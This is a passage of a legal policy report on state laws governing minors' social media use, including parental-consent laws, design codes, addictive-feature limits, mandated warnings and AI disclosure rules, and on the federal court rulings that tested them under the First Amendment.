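The Florida trial judge agreed that HB 3 was content neutral, but he thought it would fail even intermediate scrutiny. He called its restrictions "an extraordinarily blunt instrument" for protecting children from addictive features. A Mississippi judge had also found that his state's law would fail under either strict or intermediate scrutiny, because it kept minors from all content on a site, harmful or not, unless a parent consented. A content-neutral definition gives a state an easier test to meet, but the law can still fail it.

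When the Eleventh Circuit stayed the Florida injunction in November 2025, the majority stressed the limits of HB 3, which does not apply to anyone over 15 and still lets younger children use social media that lacks addictive features. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented. According to CBS News, she called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face" and objected that adults would have to identify themselves to keep using the covered platforms.

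A different panel unanimously overturned the injunction on October 14, 2026. The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) quoted Judge Kevin Newsom's explanation that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected." The injunction had kept Florida from enforcing the law for less than six months, from June to November 2025. Florida had sued Snapchat's owner, Snap, in April 2025 for allegedly opening accounts for children under 14. In a second ruling on October 14, the Eleventh Circuit sent that case back to state court.

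Georgia won the next day, but for another reason. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains that NetChoice had not given the court the evidence that *Moody* requires for a facial challenge. It had not even fully listed which of its members the law covered. Newsom, who also wrote this opinion, noted that his court had learned the same lesson "the hard way" when the Supreme Court set aside its ruling on Florida's content moderation law.

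The trial judge had also found Georgia's requirement of "commercially reasonable" age checks too vague. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that ground because NetChoice had never raised it. The court also held that Section 230 did not protect platforms from the limits on advertising to minors, since those limits concern the platforms' own use of personal data.

The Florida ruling is more useful than the Georgia ruling to a legislator looking for a template, because the court approved Florida's definition, at least provisionally. The court did not decide whether Georgia's exemptions make that law content based, so a state that copies Georgia could still lose to a plaintiff with better evidence.

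### Why Ohio won in the Sixth Circuit

Ohio's legislature passed its parental consent law as part of the 2023 state budget, according to WYSU's *Panel of federal judges upholds Ohio's age verification law on social media* (2026). A platform that signs up a child under 16 without a parent's consent can owe up to $1,000 a day at first, rising to $10,000 a day after 90 days. NetChoice calls the law a "digital-ID law," but Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that platforms do not have to check anyone's age. A platform does not break the law if a child lies about being 16.

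The trial judge permanently blocked the law in April 2025. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision two to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), and all three judges wrote separate opinions.

Judges Eric Clay and Alice Batchelder, in the majority, agreed that NetChoice could not assert the free speech rights of the minors who use its members' sites. Courts sometimes let a business argue on behalf of its customers, as the Supreme Court has done with booksellers. But they saw a conflict of interest, because the companies profit from the time children spend online and from the contracts children accept when they sign up.

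This mattered a great deal to the facial challenge. Every covered site must turn away a child who lacks parental consent, so a case about children's rights would raise much the same issue for every site. A case about the companies' rights is more complicated, because under *Moody* the answer may differ between a feed and a messaging service.

Batchelder decided the free speech claim against NetChoice because it had not shown how many of the law's applications were unconstitutional. When the trial judge asked after *Moody* whether the record was complete, NetChoice said it was, turning down a chance to add evidence. Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny applied but did not settle the question.

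Clay thought the law was content based. To decide whether children are likely to use a site, officials may consider its subject matter, its music and whether it features celebrities who appeal to children. The law also exempts sites where users only comment on stories from established news outlets. He therefore applied strict scrutiny but concluded that the law survived it. In his view, the harm came from children using social media and accepting its terms without supervision, and parental consent was a small burden aimed directly at that problem.

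The main precedent against Clay's position was *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Clay distinguished the case on the grounds that California had restricted particular content, whereas Ohio was addressing the effects of using social media at all, and that Ohio had stronger evidence of harm.

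Some of that evidence went beyond correlation. Facebook reached American colleges at different times, so researchers could compare students before and after it arrived. They found that depression rose 9 percent over its earlier level and anxiety rose 12 percent. However, Ohio's law doesn't cover college students. The US Surgeon General's advisory, which Ohio relied on, acknowledged that most earlier research was correlational and had produced a range of results. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, argued that *Brown* required a direct causal link and that Clay had excused Ohio from proving one.

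Judge Kevin Ritz, who dissented, did not see how parental consent would prevent lost sleep, bullying or depression, since a parent consents once and the child can then use the site without limit. He also thought NetChoice could speak for minors, who have little money for a lawsuit and may want to remain anonymous.

Two of the three judges therefore thought Ohio's law was content based, and only one thought it could survive strict scrutiny. That makes the law a risky template, even though Ohio won. A company could bring a narrower challenge, or a minor could sue directly. Batchelder pointed out that minors in Texas had already challenged a similar law.

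The Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in August (MediaPost, *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law*, 2026). By October, NetChoice was preparing to petition the Supreme Court (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit has allowed NetChoice to assert users' rights, and disagreement between appeals courts makes Supreme Court review more likely.

Ohio's victory did not settle the case against Tennessee, which is also in the Sixth Circuit. The Tennessee trial judge had refused an injunction because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm. In late August, the Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's request for one, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026).

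### Justice Kavanaugh on the Mississippi law

The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether a state may require parental consent for social media accounts. It came closest in August 2025, when NetChoice asked it to restore the injunction against Mississippi's law and the Court refused without giving reasons.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. But he wrote that enforcing the law "would likely violate" the First Amendment rights of NetChoice's members under the Court's precedents.

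Kavanaugh's statement is not binding, and no other justice joined it. Ritz cited it in his dissent in the Ohio case, but it did not persuade the majority. Kavanaugh wrote it before the appeals courts ruled in the Florida, Ohio and Georgia cases, so he had not seen their reasoning. For Mississippi, the refusal mattered more than the statement because it let the state enforce its law while the appeal continued.

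### Why states kept copying

Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, the earliest followers, had no rulings to consider when they passed their laws. The first injunction against one of these laws came on August 31, 2023, from a judge in Arkansas. Litigation then moved slowly. In Ohio, the trial court's final judgment came 21 months after the governor signed the law in July 2023.

Delay can't explain the later laws, because states passed them after courts had begun blocking earlier ones. Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and Tennessee acted in 2024, after judges had blocked the laws in Arkansas and Ohio. Virginia acted in 2025, after more such rulings. A Georgia trial judge counted at least eight other state laws that NetChoice had challenged by June 2025, and courts had blocked nearly all of them. Virginia's law imposed a time limit instead of a consent requirement, but it kept the kind of exemption that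 had caused legal problems in other states.

Some legislators may have expected an appeals court to be friendlier. This is most plausible in Mississippi, because the Fifth Circuit had already upheld Texas's content moderation law and its age checks for pornography sites. It is less plausible in Georgia, because the Eleventh Circuit had rejected most of Florida's content moderation law in 2022. Florida is in the same circuit, but Renner publicly predicted that the state would win. By August 2025, the State of Utah (2025), 26 other states and the District of Columbia had filed a brief supporting Florida's appeal. The brief reflects their lawyers' hopes in 2025, so it doesn't show what legislators were thinking when they voted.

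Losing in court may also have seemed cheap to the states. Ohio and Georgia defended their laws with lawyers already employed in their attorneys general's offices. The larger risk was having to pay the other side's legal fees. NetChoice requested fees in its Ohio complaint, but the Sixth Circuit's decision undid the win it needed to collect them. Arkansas and Louisiana face a greater risk of paying fees because NetChoice won final judgments there. Lackey v. Stinnie reduced the risk for states that lose only a preliminary injunction, but the Supreme Court decided it in February 2025, too late to have influenced the laws of 2023 and 2024.

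Politicians could also gain credit for protecting children whether or not the law survived. In the Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026), Andy Wilson called the Sixth Circuit's decision "a win for Ohio families." Claiming credit is easy after a win, so his statement is weak evidence of why legislators voted for the law three years earlier. The range of states that passed such laws is better evidence. Virginia had a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor when it passed its law, while Republicans controlled both in Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and Tennessee. Political appeal, helped by the low cost of defending the laws, is probably the best explanation for those passed after the first injunctions.

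## Design codes and limits on addictive features

Several states have regulated how a service works once a child is using it, whereas parental consent laws control who may open an account. Design codes set duties for how companies build services and handle children's data, and other laws limit particular features, such as personalized feeds and like counts. Courts have been most skeptical when a duty depends on what children see or how they might react to it.

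### California's design code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Britain's data protection regulator already had a code with nearly the same name, which Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, had campaigned for. Techdirt, a technology site that opposes the California law, says in *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* that she also drafted the California bill and pushed heavily for it. British law gives legislators more room to regulate speech than the First Amendment does, so copying a British duty carried a legal risk that the original had not faced.

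The act covers businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes the act's main duties. A company must write a report on how its data practices could harm children and how it will reduce those risks. The report covers topics such as product design, algorithms, autoplay and harmful content. The company must also estimate its users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children.

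Other provisions bar a company from using a child's data in a way that it has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The company also may not collect more data than the service needs, or reuse data for a new purpose, unless it can show a compelling reason that this is in the "best interests of children." A similar rule restricts dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Fines run up to $2,500 per child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one.

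### The Ninth Circuit's two decisions

NetChoice sued before the act took effect, and a trial judge blocked all of it in 2023. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel kept the injunction only for the harm reports and the provisions tied to them. California argued that the reports were about data management, not content, but the act defined data management partly by whether a service could expose children to harmful content. A company therefore had to give an opinion on what was harmful and then reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny because this compelled speech. According to the Congressional Research Service, it thought California could have encouraged voluntary filters, educated parents and children about them, or relied on existing criminal laws.

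The decision came six weeks after *Moody* had made facial challenges harder. NetChoice still won this part because every covered company had to write a report, and the requirement raised the same free speech problem for each one.

When the case returned to the trial court, the judge blocked the whole act again. She held that the definition of covered services was content based, because a company would have to look at its service's content to tell whether it appealed to children. In March 2026, the same three appeals judges disagreed. The definition covers any service that meets one of six tests. One test concerns cartoons, music and celebrities that appeal to children, but two others depend only on how many children use the service. California pointed out that children can use Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, and NetChoice had offered no evidence about services like these. Three months later,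 two Sixth Circuit judges treated a similar test in Ohio's parental consent law as content based, so a state that copies California's definition takes some risk.

The court also lifted the injunction against the age estimation requirement. A company can avoid estimating ages by giving all users the children's protections, and the provision itself does not clearly restrict content.

The limits on data and dark patterns failed because they were too vague. California said "material harm" had a plain meaning, and gave the example of using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges thought harms such as lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings were harder to judge. The law also refers to "a child," so a company with millions of young users might violate it because of one child's reaction.

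California argued that "best interests" had a settled meaning in family law. The court replied that a custody judge applies the phrase to one child, after hearing evidence about that child. A company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

Vague wording in a law is easier to fix than a requirement that compels speech. The court did not hold that the data limits violated the First Amendment. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* notes that California could delete the vague terms and keep the rest. EPIC, a privacy group, supported California in the case.

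A provision that gave companies 90 days to fix violations was blocked along with the reporting requirement. The court did not decide whether the rest of the act can operate without that provision. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the act might stay unenforced for some time. If NetChoice renews its challenge, California may again agree to delay enforcement.

### How later states rewrote the code

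Maryland passed a design code in 2024, and Nebraska and Vermont did so in 2025. South Carolina became the fifth state with one in February 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *South Carolina Becomes Fifth State to Enact Age-Appropriate Design Code*. All four newer codes limit how companies collect and use children's data. EPIC says Nebraska, Vermont and South Carolina left out the terms the Ninth Circuit found vague, but it doesn't say this of Maryland.

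Those three states acted before the March 2026 ruling, so they can't have been responding to it. They did act after an August 2024 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit described the duty to report on "material detriment to children" as "vague and onerous." Maryland had passed its code a few months before that ruling. This order of events suggests that the August 2024 ruling influenced the later wording, although the drafters may have had other reasons to change it.

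DLA Piper's *South Carolina enacts Age-Appropriate Design Code Act amid emerging legal challenges* (2026) ranks the state's law among the most prescriptive children's online safety laws so far. The law took effect the day the governor signed it. Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026) explains its duty of care, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* explains its audit requirement.

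| | California (2022) | South Carolina (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered services | Those that people under 18 are likely to use | Those that minors are "reasonably likely" to use |
| Standard of harm | Uses of data "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being | Reasonable care to prevent listed harms, including "compulsive usage" and "severe emotional distress" |
| Reporting | A report on risks to children, including harmful content | A public audit covering design features, age checks and algorithms |
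| Penalties | Fines for each child affected | Triple damages, plus personal liability for officers and employees who commit "willful and wanton" violations |

South Carolina's list of harms is more specific than "well-being," but a company must still predict how minors will react to its service. The act also requires platforms to assess how their recommendation systems and other features affect young users, and to adjust them. This requirement resembles the reports the Ninth Circuit blocked, but it may do better in court because a company can describe its autoplay settings without giving an opinion about any video. Assessing its recommendations, however, may require a company to discuss the content it recommends.

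NetChoice sued South Carolina four days after the act was signed. A month later, NetChoice (2026) asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the act restricts speech and is too vague. Holland & Knight (2026) found the same two arguments in most of the major challenges to children's online safety laws. Plaintiffs say a duty to prevent harm in effect restricts content, and companies can't tell what phrases like "compulsive usage" cover.

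In Maryland, a trial court held that the challenger had adequately alleged that the limits on data and dark patterns affected free speech. The ruling lets the claim proceed but does not decide it. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records of doctors' prescriptions, and lower courts have since applied different tests to limits on the use of data. They have been more lenient toward limits on collecting data, and a Texas trial judge found that a state rule against collecting minors' personal information did not burden speech. A state worried about a lawsuit might therefore restrict data collection more than data use.

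### Likes, feeds and private accounts

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, regulates particular features. Unless a parent consents, a platform generally may not use a minor's data to choose which posts to show them. It must also hide like and share counts in personalized feeds and make the minor's account private, so that only connected users can see or answer the minor's posts.

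In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a different panel reached opposite conclusions about likes and private accounts. It held that the rule on likes was content based because a platform could show a minor a post, and presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but could not say how many. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and it thought California could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters that hide the counts.

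The rule on private accounts applies regardless of what a post says, so the court used intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that minors who can't post to a worldwide audience have less reason to shape their habits around that audience's approval. The rule wasn't perfectly tailored, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require that.

The rule making minors' accounts private restricts more speech than the rule hiding like counts, since it keeps strangers from reading anything a minor posts. It still faced the easier legal test, because only the rule on likes singled out a particular message, even if just a number.

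NetChoice also failed to block the limits on personalized feeds. The judges thought an algorithm that responds only to users' behavior, a kind *Moody* had not addressed, probably isn't expressive, so they needed to know how each platform's feed worked. NetChoice has over a hundred members, but it named only six covered platforms and described only three. The court therefore would not let it argue the point on its members' behalf, though a company that explained its own algorithm might still win.

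SB 976 exempts sites that users visit only to buy things or review products. The court decided that this exemption did not make the law content based, but called it a close question. An Ohio trial judge had held that state's law content based because of exceptions that included one for review sites, so another state might be wise to leave such an exemption out.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act became law about three months before SB 976. The New York law bars a platform from giving a user an "addictive feed" unless it has verified that the user isn't a minor or has a parent's consent. Some platforms also need a parent's consent to send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. New York, 23 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief backing California in the SB 976 case.

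Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, reported in November that NetChoice had sued to block the New York act under the First Amendment and had also sued Vermont. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives New York an argument for its limits on feeds, but it doesn't bind courts there. New York's rule on notifications looks weaker, because the trial judge in the SB 976 case blocked California's limits on sending notifications to minors and California did not appeal.

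### How an Arkansas judge sorted features

Arkansas wrote a much broader law. Act 901 of 2025 bars platforms from using any "design, algorithm, or feature" that they know or should know causes a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked this provision for NetChoice's members in the Western District of Arkansas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). To apply *Moody*, he had to decide which parts of a platform involve speech.

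Brooks thought a state could probably restrict infinite scroll and autoplay. A platform expresses little by loading more posts automatically, and a user who has to click a button can still see the same posts. Having to click might also help some people stop. He thought the law was probably also valid where it covered appearance-altering filters, data collection and hard-to-find "delete account" buttons.

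Likes, shares and comments come from other users, so a rule against them burdens what those users say. Brooks objected that the act would take these features away from everyone because they addict some people. He was also wary of limits on the algorithms that order posts, and wrote that banning all such algorithms would be roughly like making a library shelve its books at random.

Arkansas argued that the law regulated results, not content. Judge Brooks answered that some content is known to lead to some of those results. If YouTube recommends videos based on past searches, for example, it would have to treat a search about suicide methods differently from a search for cats. He therefore applied strict scrutiny to the parts on drugs, eating disorders and suicide. He assumed the part on addiction was content neutral, but found that it failed intermediate scrutiny because it denied a feature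 to all users if any of them might become addicted.

He also found the provision too vague, for much the same reason the Ninth Circuit gave against California's data limits. Whether a platform broke the law depended on the sensitivities of an unidentified user. The following April, a judge in Arkansas blocked a related law, Act 900, partly because its strict liability for addictive practices was likely too vague, according to *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors' Social Media Access Law* (Mealey's, 2026).

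Another part of Act 901 lets parents sue over online content that promotes self-harm or suicide if their child then attempts or commits suicide. Brooks did not block it, because the attorney general said he had no power to enforce it. Relying on private lawsuits protected the provision from an early challenge, as it had with Utah's first pornography law.

South Carolina's governor signed the state's design code less than two months after this ruling. The code's duty of reasonable care resembles the Arkansas provision because both make a platform responsible for how people react to its design. But South Carolina's duty protects only minors, which partly addresses Brooks's objection that Arkansas had restricted what adults could use.

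### Texas's filtering duty

Texas's HB 18, which took effect in September 2024, required platforms to prevent users they knew to be minors from seeing material that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" harms such as eating disorders, substance abuse and bullying. A trial judge called this requirement "as content based as it gets."

In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit kept a duty in Texas's SCOPE Act blocked without deciding the free speech question. According to Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Key SCOPE Act Provision*, the court held that Section 230 preempts the duty because a state may not make platforms liable for deciding whether to show or remove other people's posts.

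Brooks had rejected a Section 230 challenge to the whole Arkansas provision because it also covered things platforms do themselves, such as hiding a "delete account" button or running Snapchat's streaks. By contrast, the Fifth Circuit said the Texas duty was "all about filtering content."

The Fifth Circuit also revived HB 18's limits on advertising to minors. Students, a mental health advocate and an advertising agency had challenged the limits, but the court held that these plaintiffs lacked standing because the law regulates platforms. Their challenge to an age-check requirement for sexual material failed because of *Paxton*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on pornography sites.

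### Can a law regulate design without regulating speech?

In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) draws some practical guidance for legislators from the two California cases. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported California's design code in court.

A law is easier to defend if it names the feature it restricts. SB 976 specified which account setting platforms had to change, and Florida's definition, which lists features such as autoplay, survived in the Eleventh Circuit. Under Act 901, platforms had to guess which of their features might harm someone.

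A law is also easier to defend in court if it doesn't depend on whether content is harmful. California's reports, Texas's filtering duty and three of the four harms in the Arkansas law all required platforms to judge what posts said or what effect they might have.

Legislators also need evidence that a restriction fits the problem, which the Congressional Research Service suggests Congress provide through hearings or written findings. Arkansas could not explain why its existing law against encouraging suicide wasn't enough. NetChoice has also lost for lack of evidence, as it did when challenging SB 976's feed provisions and the California code's definition of covered services.

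NetChoice's main objection is that a state can't regulate design without regulating speech. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says South Carolina's code would control "how websites present speech and information to their users." *Moody* offers some support, since the Supreme Court protected choices about how a feed orders posts. The layout of a newspaper's front page similarly tells readers what the editors think is important. The objection is much weaker for features like autoplay, which don't favor one post over another.

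The features that states can most safely restrict may contribute least to addiction. Brooks thought infinite scroll was a less pressing cause than unpredictable rewards. People keep checking because the next post might be interesting or someone might have liked one of theirs. Likes and ranking algorithms supply those rewards, but they are also the features most likely to count as speech. Even a chronological feed can provide unpredictable rewards, because some posts are more interesting than others.

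Brooks saw some room for regulation. He wrote that a state might be able to ban algorithms that rely mainly on how long people watch, since users could find the same posts by following particular people or topics. He also thought that making users opt in to addictive features would burden speech less than a ban. SB 976 also uses an opt-in, but a parent makes the choice.

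## Required warnings and disclosures

A state can require a company to tell people about a feature instead of restricting it. Courts are much more likely to uphold such a law when the company only has to report a fact about its own business than when it has to give an opinion or pass on a message from the state.

### Reports on content policies

California's AB 587 of 2022 required large social media companies to send the state regular reports on their terms of service. A company had to submit its current terms and describe its policies and actions on particular kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment. X Corp., which runs X (formerly Twitter), sued.

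The trial judge sided with California. According to the Congressional Research Service, he thought terms of service had "all of the hallmarks of commercial speech" because they tell potential customers about a product and the company has an economic reason to publish them. He therefore applied the lenient Zauderer standard.

The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. It distinguished disclosing a company's existing terms from reporting on types of content. A company that reports on hate speech has to reveal whether it thinks the category is worth defining and banning, which the court considered an opinion. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement, as it had a few weeks earlier to the harm reports in California's design code. It thought California could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories.

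The appeals court left the trial judge to decide whether the rest of AB 587 could operate without these reports. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law, but the duty to publish terms of service remained.

New York had a similar law on "hateful conduct," but it did not make clear whether companies had to use the state's definition of the term. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, thought the law would fail if it required that. If companies only had to publish their existing policies, the Zauderer standard would apply. Those policies might be controversial, the judges wrote, but "the fact that they are what they are is not." They asked New York's highest court to interpret the law, and it held that companies did not have to refer to the state's definition. A state can avoid California's problem by making clear in the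 law itself that companies don't have to use the state's definitions.

Some duties are harder to classify, such as Minnesota's requirement that platforms explain how they limit "excessive account interactions." A company can describe its limits as a matter of fact, but it may first have to decide what is excessive. NetChoice has sued over that law too.

A factual disclosure requirement can also fail if it is too burdensome. An Arkansas law required platforms to give parents a dashboard showing how their children used the service. The trial court applied Zauderer and still ruled against the state, because a platform would have had to collect age information from every visitor and link each child to a parent.

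### Four warning labels

Colorado passed a law on social media health warnings in 2024, and Minnesota, California and New York followed. NetChoice has sued over all four.

| State | When the warning appears | Wording | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (HB 24-1136) | To users who say they are under 18, after an hour's use in a day or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., then every 30 minutes; or under a system the platform designs | The platform's own, backed by research | Blocked in November 2025; state has appealed |
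| Minnesota (HF 2) | To every account holder, each time they open the platform | Set by the state health department | Filed April 2026; law on hold in July |
| California (AB 56) | To minors, once a day, then after three hours' use and hourly after that | Fixed text citing the Surgeon General | Filed October 2026 |
| New York (S4505) | Before a platform provides an addictive feature | Fixed text citing the Surgeon General | Filed November 2026 |

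Colorado's law gives platforms the most freedom over wording. A notice must help minors understand "the impact of social media on the developing brain" and on their health, and peer-reviewed research or a state collection of sources must support the notice. The state can fine a platform up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected user counts as a separate violation.

Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Colorado argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, since users exchange their attention and data for access. Martínez focused on the notice itself, which was not an advertisement and concerned social media in general rather than a particular product. Companies also had no economic motive to display it, because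 it might drive minors away. He concluded that the law made companies give opinions on a matter of social, political and scientific concern.

Martínez therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in children's health, but thought the state could have offered companies incentives to post notices voluntarily or informed minors itself. Colorado stressed that companies could choose their own words, but he replied that they still had to speak. The limits that *Moody* placed on facial challenges did not save the law, because every covered platform had the same duty.

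One of the law's sponsors, Senator Judy Amabile, called it "so benign," according to CPR News' *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025). The notice is a small burden compared with a ban on accounts, but even a small burden fails strict scrutiny if the state could have achieved its aim without compelling anyone to speak.

Colorado's appeal is before the Tenth Circuit. In August 2026, the state argued that the law requires "factual, research-based information" about companies' own products, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). The digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology and others had told the court that the message is "neither factual nor uncontroversial," as MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) reported.

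Colorado probably needs to persuade the Tenth Circuit both that its notices are commercial speech and that the science behind them is not seriously disputed. The Fifth Circuit treated Texas's health warnings on pornography sites as commercial because it looked at the web pages that would carry them. But it found that experts disagreed about the health effects, so it applied intermediate scrutiny instead of Zauderer. The warnings failed that test too, partly because Texas had not shown that a public information campaign would be ineffective.

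### How Minnesota rewrote its warning

Minnesota's legislature left the text of its required warnings to the state health commissioner. According to NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the health department's first guidelines, from February 2026, contained four pages of warnings on subjects from sleep to infinite scrolling but did not specify how many a platform had to show.

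NetChoice sued on April 29. On June 1, the department replaced the four pages with a single message that begins, "THE STATE OF MINNESOTA REQUIRES THIS MESSAGE." It continues, "Some studies have shown that too much social media use is linked to" anxiety, depression and other problems, and ends with a crisis line. Two days later, the state asked the judge to dismiss the case.

The lawsuit is the most likely reason for the change. The new opening addresses the complaint that users might mistake the warning for the platform's own view, and the department made the change just before defending the law in court. No judge had ruled on Minnesota's law, but the department could also learn from the Colorado decision. It could act quickly because the law lets it change the guidelines without public notice or a vote.

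The new wording is easier to defend as literally true, since some studies have found such links. NetChoice objects that it omits contrary studies, the size of the effect and what "too much" means. The opening words reduce confusion about who is speaking, but they also hurt the state's case by making it obvious that the platform is delivering a government message. In Colorado, a platform writes its own warning, so it has to express an opinion instead.

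Minnesota's trigger is also the broadest of the four. Adults must acknowledge the warning on every visit and can't turn it off, which is hard to justify as a way of protecting children. Representative Zack Stephenson, the law's sponsor, told MPR News (2026) that there was "a very clear public health interest" and that he saw no First Amendment problem.

Minnesota's social media warning label law was on hold on July 1, the day it was due to take effect, according to Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026). In August, the state was still asking the judge to throw out the case, arguing that there was "little risk" of chilling speech, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

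### Did the states copy one another?

The warnings may have spread partly because the states were responding to Surgeon General Vivek Murthy. In June 2024, he called for warning labels on social media, comparing them to those on tobacco. Colorado had already passed its law, but the other three states acted later. California's and New York's warnings both cite the Surgeon General and state that social media may benefit some young users. New York's also states that "excessive use may be associated with significant mental health harms," and California's that social media has not been proven safe for young users. The overlap suggests that one state borrowed from the other or that both used a common draft.

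The Colorado injunction could not have deterred Minnesota or California, which passed their laws before it. California's governor signed *AB 56* (2025) on October 13, while Martínez was considering NetChoice's motion. New York's legislature had also passed S4505 before the ruling, but the governor signed it seven weeks afterward, in December, so the injunction evidently did not persuade her to veto it. It is harder to tell whether the ruling has discouraged other legislatures.

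In May 2026, California joined a bipartisan group of 18 attorneys general supporting Colorado in the Tenth Circuit, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). California has its own stake in the result. Its social media warning law, AB 56, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Warning! States Continue to Worry About Social Media and Teens* (2025), and NetChoice argues that the law makes platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the state, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

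Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reported that NetChoice sued New York on November 13, 2026, and cited the Colorado injunction. The four states are in different circuits, so a Tenth Circuit decision would not bind the courts hearing the other cases. California may have the hardest task, because the Ninth Circuit has already ruled against it on both AB 587 and the design code's harm reports.

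### Training data and *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers where the datasets came from, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them, among other details.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and also owned X, sued shortly before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains that the company made two main arguments. The first is that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, valuable because competitors don't know it. Publishing the information would destroy that value, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without compensation. xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak.

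In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, but that a company has no such claim over data it submits to the government knowing that officials may disclose it. California could argue that developers had more than a year's notice of AB 2013. xAI could reply that the law also covers systems released before it passed. Much depends on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. A developer reveals little by saying it used public web pages, but a list of unusual sources could help a rival.

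Even a strong property claim may not stop the law, because courts usually remedy a taking with compensation instead of an injunction. The speech claim could be a bigger threat to the law, but AB 2013 requires developers to disclose what data they used, not to judge whether the data were good or harmful. This disclosure is closer to the terms of service that companies must still publish under AB 587 than to the reports the Ninth Circuit rejected.

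The trial court refused to issue a preliminary injunction, so California can enforce the law during xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Simpson thinks the case could still set a precedent that weakens transparency laws across the country.

### Labels on AI-generated content

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A provider must embed hidden information in images, video and audio identifying the system that made them, and let users add a visible label. It must also offer a free tool for checking whether content came from its system. The act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026.

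A label saying that an AI system made an image states a fact about the provider's product, so it is easier to defend in court than a warning about mental health. But a bare "AI-generated" label can still mislead. If a photographer uses AI to remove a lamppost from a real picture, the label might make people think the whole scene is fake. A misleading disclosure doesn't qualify for the Zauderer standard, so the outcome of a court challenge can depend on how the law defines AI-generated content.

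Legislators have not agreed on how to define AI or what content to cover. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws on identifying AI-generated content, mostly from American states and Congress, dating from January 2022 to early January 2025. Six bills did not define AI. Some definitions covered only generative AI, while others included any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations. One bill applied only to deceptive depictions of a person, and another applied to anything containing synthetic media. The paper also found little consensus on goals or methods.

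Seven of the 43 labeling bills became law, or about 16 percent. That is close to the 15 percent rate for state AI bills between 2018 and 2022, calculated from Parinandi and colleagues' figures, though the two studies chose their bills differently. Labeling bills therefore don't seem to have failed unusually often.

Business interests could still be an obstacle. Fábrega and colleagues note that labels may discourage people from using a company's tools, and that OpenAI reportedly left watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly for this reason. They don't show that such concerns defeated any particular bill.

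### Turning a fact into an opinion

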